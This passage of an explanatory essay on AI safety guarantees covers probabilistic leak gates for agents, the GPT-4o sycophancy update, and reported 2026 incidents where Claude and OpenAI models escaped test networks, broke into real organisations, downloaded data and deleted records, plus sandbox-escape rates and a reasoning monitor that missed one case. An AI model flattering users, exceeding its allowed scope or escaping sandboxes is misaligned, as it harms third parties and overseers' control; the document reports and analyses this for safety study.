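CaMeL and FIDES attach definite labels, but software often has to estimate whether a document is sensitive. A simple gate might treat a document as safe if a detector puts the chance that it is sensitive below 50%. Two documents with chances of 45% and 25% would then both pass, although the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 70%.

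Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and calculate an upper limit on the risk of the whole sequence of actions. Suppose an agent removes sensitive details from file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 90%, file B with probability 20%, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. The message leaks sensitive details if A is sensitive and the tool fails, or if B is sensitive.

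If these events are independent, the risk is

0.09 + 0.20 − 0.09 × 0.20 = 27.2%

But the tool might fail only on files like A, and its failures might never coincide with a sensitive file B. In that case, the risk is 10% + 20% = 30%, the highest value consistent with the three probabilities. If the policy blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more, the gate blocks this message only if it uses this worst-case value.

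An exact worst-case calculation has to consider every combination of events, and each new event doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single events and of pairs. The conditions on these probabilities are looser than those in the exact calculation, but every possible pattern of correlations satisfies them, so the highest risk they allow can't be below the true worst case. Like the relaxations that network verifiers use, this method gives an upper bound that is sound but may be too high.

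The tests used recorded sequences of agent actions with randomly chosen probabilities. The method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, as the theorem requires, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were over the limit. A method that assumed independence missed 8% to 40% of the actions over the limit. The new calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The comparison left out the more complicated sequences, whose exact risk would have taken too long to compute.

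The method gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a yes-or-no label, which might let through some of the work that strict labels block. It is less useful for long tasks. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. The gate then has to block the action or ask the user, which brings back approval fatigue. Engineers also have to describe in advance how each tool passes on sensitive data, and they can't do that for scripts that an agent writes during the task.

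The guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this assumption is reasonable if the detectors read only trusted data or can withstand deliberate manipulation, but they do not test it. They suggest estimating the failure rates from tests with a Clopper-Pearson bound. In a prompt injection attack, however, the attacker writes some of the data, so a detector that reads it may fail far more often than it did in the tests.

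## What deployed systems show

Commercial AI systems fail in use as well as in experiments, and companies have published enough detail about some of these failures to work out which guarantee would have prevented them. Aircraft and driverless cars provide a different kind of evidence, because regulators have to decide what proof to require before or after people's lives depend on a network.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

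On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

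OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in how the signals are weighted can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If clicks carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

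Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had just added to the training, so it was likely to share their bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the measurements looked good.

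OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section on it. But flattery is as hard to define exactly as deception, because whether praise counts as flattery depends on whether the work deserves it.

Some of the rule could be made exact, such as requiring that the answer to a multiple-choice question not change when the user mentions a favourite option. A proof of that would not cover most of what went wrong, such as encouraging someone who is angry. It would also have to account for the system prompt and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI would need a new proof whenever it changed the model, and it had made five major updates within about a year.

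OpenAI instead added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even if user trials went well. These changes should catch the same fault if it recurs, but the next fault may be one that nobody has thought to measure.

### Test networks with an open connection

In a series of incidents at Anthropic, the missing guarantee was much simpler, namely that a test machine could not reach the internet. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September.

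In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't limit where the model could search.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: trying every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs as they came in, and reading the transcripts and network records more carefully afterwards. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching live would have had time to step in. Anthropic had switched off its products' usual cybersecurity safeguards because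 the tests are meant to measure what the underlying model can do. This made the network's isolation more important.

The incidents became known only after OpenAI reported a similar one on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed the fourth because the review had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

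The guarantee "No message from a test machine leaves the test network" would have prevented all this, and it concerns only cables, firewalls and their settings. Engineers can enforce it without knowing what Claude will do, just as Bhattarai and Vu's gate works for any output of the model. But their theorem assumes that every action passes through the gate, and here there was an open path around it.

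Two other incidents from the same summer would have needed different guarantees:

| Test | State of the boundary | What a guarantee would have had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Missing by mistake | The network's connections and settings |
| OpenAI's test | In place, but with an unknown flaw | The code of the isolating software |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Internet access left on deliberately | Which outside systems the model may contact, and what it may do there |

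In the second case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A correct configuration would not have been enough to prevent this. In the third case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

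Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised this view and attributed the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented them.

It also checked whether its monitors would have helped. The new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. A firewall cannot fail in this way, since it does not read the reasoning.

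### Deleted records

One of Anthropic's four incidents also destroyed data. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web domain. Anthropic found that in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

An exact monitor can prevent every deletion only if it sees each one before it happens. Here the records were on someone else's server. From Anthropic's side, a command to delete them may look like any other web request, especially if the connection is encrypted, so the safe rule would have been to block the connection altogether.

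The owner of a database can give a stronger guarantee. For example, the storage software could keep a copy of every deleted record for 30 days, whichever account deleted it. Engineers can state that rule exactly and test or verify the code that enforces it. The rule would work against a mistaken employee as well as an AI agent, provided neither can switch it off. It would not undo the theft of the downloaded data, and preventing such theft requires a separate guarantee about who can read the records. In Anthropic's incidents, the models mostly got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and parts of a system that required no login.

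### Fewer escapes in later tests

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it reported that the model used files or credentials from outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

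*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test for sandbox escape. An agent gets a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test uses 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some prompts stress urgency or ask for a search, but none permits the agent to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first, so an escape does no damage.

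The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reached outside, or tried to | – | 21–32% |
| Used something found there | 39% | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Used it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed | 25.8% | 0.6–1.6% |

By the last measure, the newest models are at least 16 times better than Mythos 5. They still reach outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios, so they have mainly improved at leaving alone what they find. Anthropic has not fully established why, but it suspects that training on examples with clear boundaries helped.

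Simple additions lower the rates further. Telling the model what kind of sandbox it was in, what it was not allowed to access, and when to stop and report a problem reduced how often it reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. When Anthropic combined these instructions with a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and a program that checks each command before it runs, unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

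A rate of 0% is still an empirical estimate. If a model ran once through each of 1,700 scenarios without failing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.18%, equivalent to about 1,800 failures in a million similar tasks. Anthropic says the figures are not probabilities for real use and the measures do not replace fixing the sandbox.

### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation authorities want evidence that a system is safe before it flies. No feasible amount of testing can show that its catastrophic failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours, so they have long relied on control over how engineers build the software. Developers write down what the program must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. This tracing fails for a neural network because nobody can identify the weights that implement a given requirement.

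The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a replacement called learning assurance. Developers first define the network's operational design domain, the conditions in which it will work, such as the range of altitudes, weather and lighting. They must then show that the training and test data cover this domain, that the network performs well on data it has not seen, and that it still does so when the input changes slightly. Finally, they check that the version running on the aircraft's hardware behaves like the one they trained. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal along these lines. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

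In its 2024 AI roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA wants to start with applications where a failure would do little harm.

Engineers have drafted a joint aviation standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It treats the trained model as a design that programmers turn into ordinary software or hardware. Existing aviation standards can cover that implementation. The new material covers how the model is developed, including the data, the training and the limits of the operational design domain.

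Formal proof has a supporting role. A 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard lets developers replace some tests with proofs, if the method is sound. For neural networks, EASA names formal methods as one way to show stability. In 2023 it published a joint study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that applied them to a network estimating how long a mechanical bearing will last. The ACAS Xu proofs could also be used to show stability, but they would not show that the training data were adequate or that the specification was right.

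By late 2025, neither EASA nor the FAA had announced approval of an airborne neural network for a safety-critical function on this basis. The first such networks may well fly with a simple backup controller, like the draining program for the water tank. This arrangement is called run-time assurance, and a standard for it already exists.

### Driverless cars and crash statistics

No US federal agency approves the software in driverless cars before use. Some states, including California, require permits, and companies have to report crashes to the federal government. The main evidence that these cars are safe therefore comes from comparing them with human drivers.

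Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the longest record. A peer-reviewed 2025 comparison by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%. The cars were very probably safer by this measure, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare.

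Deaths are rarer still. US traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. Over the distance in the study, that rate would mean 0.7 deaths, too few to tell a safe driver from an average one. By the rule of three, even a company with no deaths would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the national average, and city streets have a different rate from the nation as a whole. Human crash rates are uncertain too, because many minor crashes never reach police records and researchers have to estimate how many.

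A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal while children are getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported around twenty cases, which had little effect on the injury statistics.

A verifier could check that the software that decides when to stop never lets the car pass a school bus showing its stop signal, taking the bus's position and signal as given. The proof would have to assume that the network recognised the bus from the car's cameras and other sensors, and how often it does so is again a statistic.

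Statistics are better evidence of safety for self-driving cars than for chatbots in one respect. Waymo tests its cars on the same streets where they operate, and most people on those streets are not trying to cause a crash. A safety estimate becomes less reliable when Waymo changes the software, enters a new city or operates in weather its cars have rarely driven in.

### Whether the law should demand guarantees

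Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argue that requiring hard guarantees from AI technology is "practically impossible". They draw on their experience with DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies in the style of Aswath Damodaran, their colleague at New York University. Unlike Damodaran, DBOT may give different answers when asked twice about the same company with no new information. About two-thirds of its valuations lie within roughly 7% of their average, and Dhar and Sedoc could not remove the remaining variation. A new OpenAI model that was meant to be less sycophantic also made DBOT's assessments of financial markets more pessimistic.

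Dhar and Sedoc conclude that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI. Companies would have to state how much a system's answers vary, and the acceptable amount would depend on the purpose, with more variation allowed in a house design than in advice on mental health. An AI companion might need age checks, limits on the relationship and a way to detect users at risk. Their model is finance, where fines in the 1990s and later laws led firms to set up compliance departments.

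This would deal with some harms sooner than proof could, but variance is a poor measure of safety, since DBOT could be consistently wrong. Some of the variation is also less fundamental than Dhar and Sedoc suggest, because engineers can make a language model's answers repeatable, as Thinking Machines Lab did. Their claim about guarantees is too broad if "the technology" includes the software around a model, since the barrier missing from Anthropic's tests was a well-understood technology.

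Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, often compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator has to show by careful analysis that the chance of a serious accident is below a set limit. An operator who said that the reactor was too complicated to analyse would not get a licence. Russell wants regulators to put the same burden of proof on developers of powerful AI. If developers cannot show that a large neural network meets the limit, he thinks they should build a kind of system that they can analyse.

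Russell's demand allows some risk, unlike the absolute guarantee that Dhar and Sedoc dismiss, but it is still very hard to meet. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail and can trace how those failures combine, whereas a language model has no such list of parts. If the limit for a catastrophe were one in 100 million per year, no test could confirm it, so the evidence would have to come from proofs about the system and a trustworthy model of its surroundings. A strict version of Russell's rule would amount to a ban on today's most capable general-purpose models.

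Russell would accept that consequence because, on this view, a company that cannot tell how dangerous its product is should not release it. Dhar and Sedoc would allow the release and control how people use the product. Their approach works best for harms that a regulator can see and correct afterwards, such as bad financial advice. It works much less well for a harm so large that nobody could revise the rules afterwards.
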